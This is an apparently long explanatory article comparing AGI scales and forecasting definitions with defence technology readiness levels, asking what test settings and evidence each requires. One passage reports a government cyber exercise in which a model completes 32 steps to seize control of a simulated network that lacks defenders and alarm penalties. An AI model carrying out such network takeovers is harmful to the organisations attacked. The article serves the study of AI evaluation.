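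Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of performance. Some researchers claimed in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is "not reliably correct", does not yet combine generality with enough performance. They do not specify a number of trials, an acceptable failure rate or a minimum period of use.

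"Levels of AGI" suggests that developers publish a system's mixture of performance levels in its model card, a document that describes a model for users and regulators. A buyer could then learn, for example, that a system was Expert at programming but only Emerging at arithmetic. The paper does not suggest that developers also report how often the testers ran the system, or under what conditions.

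Google DeepMind has since produced a separate test of reliability, a benchmark of 544 prompts that Kelly (2026) announced in November 2026 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that it checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time and not just once. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, if its errors are independent. Such a benchmark could supply part of the record that an assessor wants, but it measures consistency on set questions and not performance in use.

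### DALL-E 2: Expert in theory, Competent in practice

Morris and colleagues note that a system may not perform at its level when people use it. Their example is DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. They estimate that it is an Expert narrow system, meaning that it performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its images are better than most people could draw. They keep it below Level 4 because it draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible text.

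The reason "Levels of AGI" gives does not quite support the grade. Most people draw badly, so drawing better than most people is much easier than matching the top tenth of those who can draw. The estimate may still be right, but only a comparison with skilled illustrators could show that.

"Levels of AGI" adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it too hard to write instructions that get the best results. It cites user studies and the existence of online marketplaces where skilled "prompt engineers" sell their instructions.

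Suppose testers gave the same model and the same 20 picture briefs to 50 prompt engineers and 50 ordinary users. The engineers might get pictures at the Expert level and the ordinary users pictures at the Competent level. A readiness assessor would treat the difference in users as a difference in the environment, as with the helmet-mounted display that vehicle commanders had used but infantry soldiers had not.

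The table lists DALL-E 2 only once, as Expert. Morris and colleagues concede that its performance could differ by a whole level between two conditions of use, but their scale has no way to record the difference. A reader who sees only the table cannot tell whether "Expert" describes the best result a skilled user could get or the result a typical user would get. Other entries could leave out similar differences.

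Morris and colleagues conclude that designers should build ecologically valid benchmarks, which they describe here as measuring "deployed rather than idealized performance". This goes further than the wording of Principle 5. People already value making a picture from a description, so choosing a better task would not have revealed the problem with the interface. Testers would have to change who operates the system, which is a demonstration condition. They could do this before release by recruiting ordinary users. But Morris and colleagues do not explain how the result would affect the system's level, such as whether DALL-E 2 would drop to Competent or receive two grades.

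Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest a way to investigate such gaps. Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities compared with people's. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. They cap extreme values, for example at three standard deviations. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics test and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. A model's results across tasks form its jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index measures their spread, which is 1.50 in this example.

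Morris, Altman and colleagues propose comparing the profile from benchmarks with the one that users experience. A marked difference could mean that users cannot obtain the benchmarked performance, as with DALL-E 2, or that the benchmark does not represent real tasks well. The comparison would need the full profiles rather than the index alone. If real use lowered both of Gemini's results by one standard deviation, the spread would stay the same, so the index would not reflect the loss. They illustrate the method with benchmark scores only and do not measure a profile from users' experience.

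### Why the levels of autonomy do not fill the gap

Morris and colleagues have a second scale, for autonomy, which deals with how people use AI and so might seem to supply the missing conditions. They pair each of its six levels with the performance and generality that "unlock" it, meaning that people could probably deploy AI successfully in that role:

| Autonomy level | How people and AI share the work | Capability at which the role is likely to succeed |
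|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | None needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, while people guide it or do parts of the task | Expert AGI |
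| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Virtuoso AGI (Level 4, later renamed Exceptional) or superintelligence |

On the performance scale, "Expert" means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but on the autonomy scale it means that the AI leads the work.

An autonomy level describes how a person and an AI system divide the work, not how much evidence there is that the system can do its share. Two law firms might both use a language model at autonomy level 2, as a consultant that summarises documents on request. One firm chose the model after a trial on its own disorganised case files, and the other after reading about its exam score. The first firm knows far more about how the model performs in their kind of work.

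Morris and colleagues also start from a capability and work out which roles it makes possible, so someone must establish the capability first. The autonomy level at which a system is used does not show whether this has been done. People may choose less autonomy than the system could handle. For example, a learner may need a car without automation even when fully self-driving cars are widely available. A developer can also release an unready system as an autonomous agent.

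Morris and colleagues come close to describing a test environment when they introduce this scale, listing the interface, task, scenario and end-user as features of the context that strongly affect risk. These features overlap with what DoD's assessors examine when they define an environment for software. But Morris and colleagues use them to judge the risks of deploying a system with given capabilities, whereas DoD uses them to define the conditions in which a technology must work to reach a given TRL.

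### The cognitive framework of 2026

Burnell and colleagues provide much of the procedure that the 2023 paper lacks. To compare a system with people on each of the ten faculties, evaluators would use a broad set of cognitive tasks. The tasks should vary in format, because quirks in one task's structure can distort scores. They should be private, so that a system cannot have learned the answers in training. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

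This protocol is more specific about several of the assessor's questions. Evaluators test the whole system and give the people in the sample the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the system. The accountants in the example would get the auditing software if the AI system had it. Evaluators must also quantify the uncertainty in their results, partly because the same system can perform very differently when it repeats a complex task.

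The protocol does not require the test setting to resemble any place where people would use the system. Testing the system and the people under equal conditions makes the comparison fair, but evaluators could do that by giving both a short, tidy exercise.

Many of the framework's tests even work better in an artificial setting, because evaluators need to isolate particular faculties to diagnose a system's weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead. Somebody using the system for historical research would presumably want it to search, so evaluators may have to remove a tool that is part of normal use. On the readiness scale, such a setting would be a laboratory environment.

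Burnell and colleagues write that cognitive benchmarking is "not a substitute for applied, end-to-end evaluations", and that anyone who deploys a system in a specific context must also test it on the important workflows there. They see the two kinds of test as complementary. Cognitive tests can help to explain failures, while deployment tests can inform decisions about release. But deployment results do not enter the cognitive profile, so a system could outperform 99% of the human sample on all ten faculties without having been tested on any real workflow.

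A readiness assessor might accept a profile of the ten faculties as evidence if a well-supported theory connected them with performance at work, just as DoD accepts calculations and scale models for a ship's hull of a familiar type. Burnell and colleagues expect such connections. For example, a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long tasks with many steps. But they acknowledge that researchers still need to show this empirically. They also measure response speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. A system could therefore have an excellent profile and still be too slow for its intended use.

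Many of the tests don't exist yet. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they launched a competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Attention includes ignoring distractions, and social cognition includes negotiation, so designers might well put noise or other people into their tests. The protocol would also allow written questions about an imaginary negotiation.

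## Test conditions in other AGI scales and definitions

Like Google DeepMind's levels, some other AGI scales and definitions don't specify a test setting. Others would test the system in a stranger's kitchen or have it trade with real money. Two AI companies measure how much of their own research their models do.

### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed its employees a five-level scale for tracking its progress toward AGI. The news agency Bloomberg reproduced the document, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its definitions, which are one line each:

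1. **Chatbots** can hold a conversation.
2. **Reasoners** solve problems as well as people do.
3. **Agents** can take actions.
4. **Innovators** can help with invention.
5. **Organizations** can do the work of an organization.

None of these definitions specifies a setting. The news site Quartz adds that a Reasoner should match a person with a doctorate "but no access to tools", and that an Agent can act for its user for "several days".

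The restriction on tools applies to the person in the comparison, so it affects how high the standard is, not where the test happens. The period of several days is a loose demonstration condition. An agent could spend three days rearranging a real traveller's flights during a strike or booking imaginary flights on a copy of an airline's website. Both would fit the definition, but a mistake would strand somebody only in the first case.

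The definition of Level 5 requires only that a system can do the work of an organization, not that it be tested in a real one. A company could claim the level after a simulation in which other AI models played the customers, suppliers and tax office.

None of the five levels is called AGI, so Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* where AGI was on the scale. OpenAI had already defined AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition selects tasks by economic value, but an evaluator could still test a system on either work for a paying client or an exercise based on that work.

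### *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into separate abilities according to how people's scores on many kinds of test vary together. The scale has ten domains, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. An AI that scores 100% is an AGI. In the paper's assessment, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%.

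Hendrycks and colleagues set some precise conditions for individual tests, mainly tests of memory, but they don't require a test in a workplace or any other place of use. They deliberately exclude economic measurements and caution that their score does not directly predict automation.

In one memory test, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and has to answer questions about its plot after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In another, a user teaches it a procedure for cleaning a certain kind of dataset and gives it one to clean after a week's worth of experiences. Evaluators have to start a new session for the second part of each memory test and disable external tools such as internet search.

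These rules stop a system from passing without using the ability being tested. A language model can appear to remember a story because the whole text is still in its context window, the material it can process at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Starting a new session removes the story from the context window, so the system can recall it only if it has stored it.

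The conditions in a readiness assessment are meant to reproduce the stresses of use, but these rules are not. The story test does not specify what input the system should receive during the 48 hours. An evaluator could fill them with random text, or could have the user rewrite the ending twice and discuss three other stories with similar characters. The second version would be closer to how an author would use the system and probably much harder.

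Hendrycks and colleagues let anybody grade a system and use the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a high score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend rephrasing questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This makes the definition hard to game with one leaderboard, but two graders can arrive at different scores because one of them chose harder conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable, whereas DoD has a review team define the environment before it assigns a level.

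Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under this framework systems are "tested once and scored". The memory tests need at least two sessions, but graders don't have to repeat them. He also objects that equal weights would let a system earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

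*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a few favourable ones. But the paper notes that the definition doesn't include "transfer to novel conditions". Breadth here means covering many kinds of ability, and a system could cover them all under the conditions most familiar to it.

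Under the same framework, it is unclear whether a system must show an ability without being prompted. At least one of the memory tests requires this. The user states a preference, such as how to sign off emails to a partner, and a week later the system has to apply it without a reminder. For most abilities, though, a good answer to a direct question might be enough. An assistant could then pass a test by picking out urgent messages when asked, even if it never did so on its own in an office.

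### A stranger's kitchen and a real marketplace

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Other people turned his doubt into a test for AGI. The robot has to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a harder version, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, as one of several challenges for AI. Barnett later used it for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*.

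The kitchen must be arbitrary, so the developer cannot choose it. A realistic kitchen can still be easy if the developer has spent six months training the robot in it. In an arbitrary kitchen, the coffee may be in an unexpected container and the worktop may be obstructed. On the readiness scale, somebody's kitchen would count as an operational environment for a domestic robot even if the developer had chosen it.

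But neither Wozniak nor Marcus specified how many homes the robot should be tested in. Suppose a robot can make coffee in 80% of homes. It has an 80% chance of passing a test in one randomly chosen home, but only about an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten if it is tested in ten. Testing in ten homes gives some idea of how widely the result holds, while a single success mostly shows that the task is possible for the robot.

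Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing AI in an operational environment for office work. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The system would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers and sell to customers, and a person would step in only for a few approvals. Customers could complain and competitors could cut prices, as in regular use.

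The result would also depend on luck. If a mediocre system had a one in fifty chance of choosing a product that suddenly became fashionable, a company that paid for 200 attempts could expect four successes and announce one of them. A success is weak evidence of the system's ability unless the test limits the number of attempts or requires companies to report all of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI even more commercially, as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A company could hardly show this without deploying the system to a huge number of customers. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. A profit threshold therefore tests the AI in a very realistic setting but doesn't isolate its contribution, since marketing, market power and a patient investor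 could account for much of the money.

*The Tong Test* (Peng et al., 2023) proposes testing AGI in a virtual world where a system has a body, handles objects and interacts with other characters. The platform can generate an unlimited number of tasks, and evaluators can repeat dangerous ones, such as a kitchen fire, without causing real damage. The scale has five levels and covers a system's values as well as its abilities.

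Such a simulation could count as a relevant environment in DoD's sense, but somebody would have to show that it was realistic enough. It might leave out details such as slippery cups or customers who change the subject, and a system that did well in it could then fail on those details outside it.

### Laird and Wray's list of environment characteristics

A kitchen is one setting, and an AGI should be able to work in many. The cognitive scientists John Laird and Robert Wray approached the problem more generally. In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010), they listed eight characteristics of the environment, the tasks and the agent itself that call for human-level intelligence:

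- The environment is complex and contains many kinds of objects that affect one another.
- The environment changes while the agent is working.
- Patterns that matter to the task occur over different lengths of time.
- Other agents affect how well the agent does.
- Tasks can be complex, varied and new to the agent.
- The agent perceives and acts on the world in complex but limited ways.
- The agent has limited computing resources.
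- The agent exists continuously over a long period.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted this list with small changes in their research roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They then described scenarios for measuring progress, including learning video games, going to preschool or school, and Wozniak's coffee test.

Evaluators could use the list to check whether a test setting is demanding enough. A written exam has few of the characteristics, because the questions don't change while the candidate answers them, nobody else interferes, and the exam is over in a few hours. Managing a small hotel for a month has nearly all of them, because guests change their plans, pipes can burst, and bookings follow weekly and yearly patterns, although the yearly pattern would be hard to learn in a month.

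Laird and Wray used the characteristics to work out what an AI system's design must include. For example, an agent that exists for years needs a way to learn continuously, and one with limited computing resources cannot consider every option. They weren't designing a test, so the list doesn't specify how complex an environment has to be, or whether a system could reach some intermediate level in a setting with only four of the characteristics.

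Laird and Wray's list also overlaps only partly with DoD's five kinds of environment for software, which cover likely attackers. The list includes "other agents", but these could be helpful colleagues rather than adversaries. A hotel simulation with only honest guests could therefore satisfy the list and still omit the fraudulent booking that a readiness assessor would want to see.

### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

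The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They rate AI systems from 1 to 5 in nine domains, including language, creativity and robotic intelligence. A system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability in that domain, so the indicators measure progress toward something like AGI, though none of the levels is called AGI. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* describes the indicators as a beta version that the OECD would keep up to date in 2026.

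The level descriptions do mention controlled and unstructured settings. For robots and vision systems, the environment becomes less orderly at each level, as these summaries of the OECD descriptions show:

| Level | Robotic intelligence | Manipulation | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Highly structured and controlled environments" | Well-organised spaces without obstacles | Highly controlled, with almost no variation |
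| 2 | Semi-structured, with some variability | Low to moderate clutter | Some variability under carefully prepared conditions |
| 3 | Moderate variability, such as changes in the weather | Moderate clutter and distractions | Known variations |
| 4 | Changing and uncertain conditions | Significant clutter, with some objects hidden | Large differences in lighting and appearance |
| 5 | "Unstructured settings" | Any environment, even an extremely cluttered one | Every variation that a person might encounter |

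The scales for mental abilities also mention environments, but less regularly. On the language scale, a level 5 system works "in real-life environments". On the problem-solving scale, level 3 problems resemble word problems in standardised exams, while a level 4 system has to notice for itself that a complex social situation contains a problem. The OECD observes that human expertise depends partly on making sense of everyday, unstructured situations, which tests of both people and AI often leave out.

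These descriptions resemble the readiness scale's progression from laboratory to operational environment, but the OECD's levels depend on how difficult an environment the system can handle. A technology can reach a high TRL in a fairly simple environment if that is where people will use it. Robotic vacuum cleaners, which the OECD gives as an example of level 1, have reached TRL 9, since millions of them work in people's homes. A robot that could care for a disabled person at home would belong at level 5, but an early version that worked only in a mock-up flat at a university would be far down the readiness scale.

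The levels also don't require anybody to test the system in the environment they describe. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of a capability to reach a level. An expert group judged whether systems did so, using evidence that varied between domains:

- For vision, the experts examined 120 applications, choosing ones that performed fairly robustly. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5.
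- For manipulation, the expert identified 11 benchmark tasks but none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively.
- For knowledge, learning and memory, the rating came from an analysis of how systems are designed and what that design makes possible.
- For robotic intelligence, the experts combined published research with workshops and interviews.

The experts gave both vision and memory a 3, but they based the vision rating partly on systems built for actual applications and the memory rating on an analysis of designs. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024 and are badly out of date, but updating them would not remove this difference in the evidence. A reader who wants to know whether a system has worked in an unstructured setting would have to check the evidence behind the rating.

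The OECD's creativity scale is an odd exception. Its examples for level 5 include an autobiographical bestseller that critics admire and a fashion style that dominates the market. Nobody could establish either in a test, because the evidence is the public's reaction after release. Although these are only examples, they come close to making deployment part of a level, which Morris and colleagues rejected on principle.

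### Research work inside AI companies

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that public benchmarks show much about what models can do but not how much they speed up the development of AI itself. The article calls for direct evidence of this effect from inside AI companies.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic presented the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much responsibility Claude has for pieces of the company's own AI research and development. At the level labeled AL4, Claude "leads" the work while people supervise. Anthropic put the share of work at this level at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. It disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

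In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI based its claim on its own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

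In readiness-scale terms, both measures concern an operational environment, because the systems work on real research in the organisation that uses them. They have to deal with vague instructions from colleagues and untidy code, and a researcher who receives a wrong result may lose a week. The other schemes discussed here draw less directly on regular use.

A share of work doesn't measure capability the way a test score does. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks and its model leads 26 of them. The company then adds 30 routine tasks that it would not have bothered with before, and lets the model lead them all. The share rises to 43% although the model is the same. The share could also rise because managers became more willing to delegate, or fall because the remaining problems were harder. To interpret a change in the share, an outsider would need to know how the mix of tasks changed.

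Both companies also assessed themselves, and both have commercial reasons to report progress. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's earlier claims about the model Opus 4.6, but not the later index, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review cited METR research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers, meaning answers that match reality on average, from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. Ratings by a company's own models avoid the particular biases of employees but may have others, so someone outside the company would have to check a sample.

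The measures also cover a narrow range of uses. AI research depends heavily on programming and mathematics, and the staff of an AI company know their model's weaknesses unusually well. The results are good evidence about this one workplace, but predicting how the system would do in a hospital or a primary school would need further evidence from other settings.

### Conditions written for a forecast

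People who bet on a date for AGI need a definition that somebody can apply when the time comes. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has drawn forecasts from more than 1,700 people. Its criteria appear in full in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. A single, unified system must be able to do four things:

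1. It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and with people, and try to expose the machine.
2. Given suitable robotic hands and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
3. It answers on average 90% of the questions correctly in a large test of knowledge from many fields, with at least 75% in every field.
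4. It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview, with only its first answer to each counting.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, by March 2026 Metaculus had dropped the minimum of 75% in every field, so a system could make up for a weak field with strong ones.

The conditions are quite detailed where a dispute is likely. For the Turing test, for example, the criteria specify the length of the conversation, the kinds of message and the instructions to the judges, who should ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. This is a stressing condition, as in a readiness test, because the judges look for whatever the system does worst. For the model car, the criteria specify the scale (1:8) but not the room, so a robot could assemble it on a clear table under perfect lighting, with every part laid out in advance.

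The criteria are less strict about evidence. The system must be able to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus considers the test well designed. One success doesn't show whether a system passes nine times out of ten or three.

The version of the question that Manifold copied can resolve without a demonstration of all four abilities, through either a "confident credible statement by its developers" that their system meets the criteria or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, can also resolve through a demonstration or a developers' statement, with disputes settled by a vote.

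Accepting the developer's word is sensible for a forecast, because the question has to resolve eventually, a developer may have no interest in building a toy Ferrari, and forecasters mostly want to know roughly when such a system existed. A readiness assessor who has to approve a technology for an aircraft cannot accept the manufacturer's word on the same terms. The Metaculus criteria show that people can write test conditions for a general system in a few paragraphs, and that they will relax those conditions when only a question's closing date is at stake.

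### Attempts to combine readiness and generality

Researchers have adapted technology readiness levels several times to grade how ready an AI technology is for use, and *RAIL* (2026) lists a number of these versions. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a readiness framework for military AI that covers only systems with specific tasks and explicitly excludes AGI.

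*Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) comes closest to combining TRLs with AGI levels. It plots a technology's TRL against its generality. In its charts, narrow versions of a technology reach high TRLs while more general versions remain at lower ones. For example, a voice assistant that sets timers and plays music might be at TRL 9, while one that could run a whole household would still be experimental.

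This method applies TRLs to general systems by having an assessor first specify how general a version is meant to be, then determine where that version has worked. It still measures readiness and generality separately, and a system doesn't have to pass a test in a particular environment to count as more general. A keyword search of research preprints found no proposal to make readiness-style environments a requirement for AGI levels, though one search is weak evidence that no such proposal exists.

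The following table compares the requirements of the schemes:

| Scheme | Setting required | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | None | None specified in the reported definitions |
| AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | No place of use; memory tests need a delay, a new session and no external tools | Success at tasks in ten domains, which anyone may grade |
| Wozniak's and Marcus's kitchen tests | An unfamiliar home or an arbitrary kitchen | The finished coffee or competent cooking; no number of kitchens |
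| Suleyman's test | A real online marketplace | $1 million from $100,000 within months |
| Tong test | A simulated physical and social world | Performance on generated tasks, graded on five levels |
| Laird and Wray's list | None for a test; describes the world an AGI must cope with | None; the list guides design |
| OECD indicators | None for a test; levels describe environments a system can handle | Experts' judgement that it performs consistently and reliably |
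| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Anthropic's own research and development | Ratings by Anthropic's models |
| OpenAI's automated research intern | OpenAI's own research, under human direction | OpenAI's own measurements |
| Metaculus question | A two-hour conversation with hostile judges; no setting for the robot's task | One demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a committee vote |

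## Realistic tasks, realistic settings, and how results change between them

AGI schemes that require realism differ in the kind they require. The kitchen tests require a real place, while DeepMind's principle of ecological validity requires tasks that people value. Ecological validity is how well a test represents the real-world activity that people use it to draw conclusions about. A test can have it in one respect and lack it in another. For example, a robot could cook a common family dish in a kitchen that its developer built for the test.

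### Four parts of a realistic test

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that it indicates. According to *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, Martin Orne later adapted it to mean whether experimental findings generalise beyond the laboratory. Most people now use it in Orne's broader sense.

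Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, complain that researchers often dismiss experiments as ecologically invalid without giving their criteria. They compare this with a dispute from the end of the 19th century. Edward Thorndike had put hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. Mills objected that cats can't be expected to act naturally in small enclosures. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situation unnatural without pointing to anything concretely wrong with it.

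Holleman and colleagues take Thorndike's side. They want researchers to name the specific context they want to study and stop appealing to "the real world", which has no definite properties. A laboratory may even be the right place for a study. An unfamiliar room is suitable for studying how children react to a strange situation, but it is a poor place to learn how they behave at home. Readiness assessors similarly ask what a technology is for before they decide whether a test environment is relevant.

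In 2001 Mark Schmuckler proposed judging an experiment on three dimensions: the stimuli, the task or response, and the research context. Brunswik had wanted researchers to choose not only representative people for an experiment but also representative stimuli, tasks and situations. For AI, these ideas suggest dividing a test into four parts. Suppose a railway company wants to test a system that answers complaints:

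- The task is realistic if the complaints come from last year's mailbox, and artificial if the tester made them up.
- The setting includes the company's software, its incomplete records and the queue of other complaints. A tester who pastes all the relevant facts into one message has removed most of it.
- The people involved are the customers, who may leave out the date of travel or lose their temper, and the staff who check the replies.
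- The scoring is realistic if it reflects what the company needs, such as a correct refund and a customer who doesn't write again. A comparison with a model answer is only a substitute.

DoD would count users as part of the environment for software. Separating users from the setting makes it easier to see why a result changed, but anyone who prefers DoD's definition has to add the effects of users and setting together.

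### GDPval and a simulated company network

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval is hard to classify because its tasks are much more realistic than their setting. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to turn their own work into test tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

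Other experts from the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with the professional's, without being told which is which. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That score is now out of date, but the test is still a useful example of realistic work in an artificial setting.

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one message and accepts one answer. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people at work often have to find out what the task is before they can do it.

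One test of this used requests shortened to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is arguably a more realistic setting rather than a harder task, because the model had to produce the same work from the same files, without help that an office seldom provides.

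The benchmark's scoring also doesn't measure whether an employer could use the work, since a document can lose a comparison and still be useful. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses most often called its work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens to the time saved when a person has to check the work. In the formula below, *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time an expert needs to review the result, *H* is the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and *w* is the chance that the model's product beats the expert's. If the expert tries the model once and does the task personally when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

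*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, taking about 4.5 minutes, and won 39% of comparisons. If the expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task whenever the model does not win, the expected time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. This makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. The calculation understates the speedup because it assumes the expert starts again even when the model's work is usable, but it also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

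The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network that is partly realistic and partly artificial. In an exercise called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

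The steps resemble those of a real attack, and control of the network is a clear measure of success. But the network has no active defenders and lacks the defensive tools that companies often use. The model is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. A success therefore shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network, and the institute did not claim that it could take over a well-defended one. DoD's assessors, who ask about likely attackers and their methods, would similarly ask about likely defenders here.

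| Part of the test | GDPval | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Realistic: based on professionals' own work | Realistic: a long chain of linked attack steps |
| Setting | Artificial: full context in one message | Mixed: connected machines, but without common defensive tools |
| People involved | No clients or colleagues to consult | No defenders |
| Scoring | Experts' blind preference between two products | Steps completed, with no penalty for being noticed |

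### The same patches with a different judge

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users or developers reported in open-source software. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader runs tests to check whether it works. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR changed only, or almost only, the scoring, by asking whether the software's maintainers would accept the patches.

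METR asked four active maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only about 68% of them. Since a perfect score was evidently unrealistic, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

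Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

The gap comes from the standard of acceptance, not from an easier task or a different setting, because the maintainers judged the same patches that the grader had passed. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

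The review was somewhat artificial. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore the rule that a patch should come with its own tests, which favored the models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date. METR's evidence on whether the gap was widening was weak, because the result depended on which models METR included.

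In early 2025, METR showed that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. METR thinks the difference between the two kinds of grading makes this result slightly less surprising. But the study also differed from the benchmark in its tasks, its setting and the developers' role, so grading can explain only some of the contrast.

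### When members of the public use the model

The largest drop came when a model received medical cases through ordinary people rather than directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine falling ill in written scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

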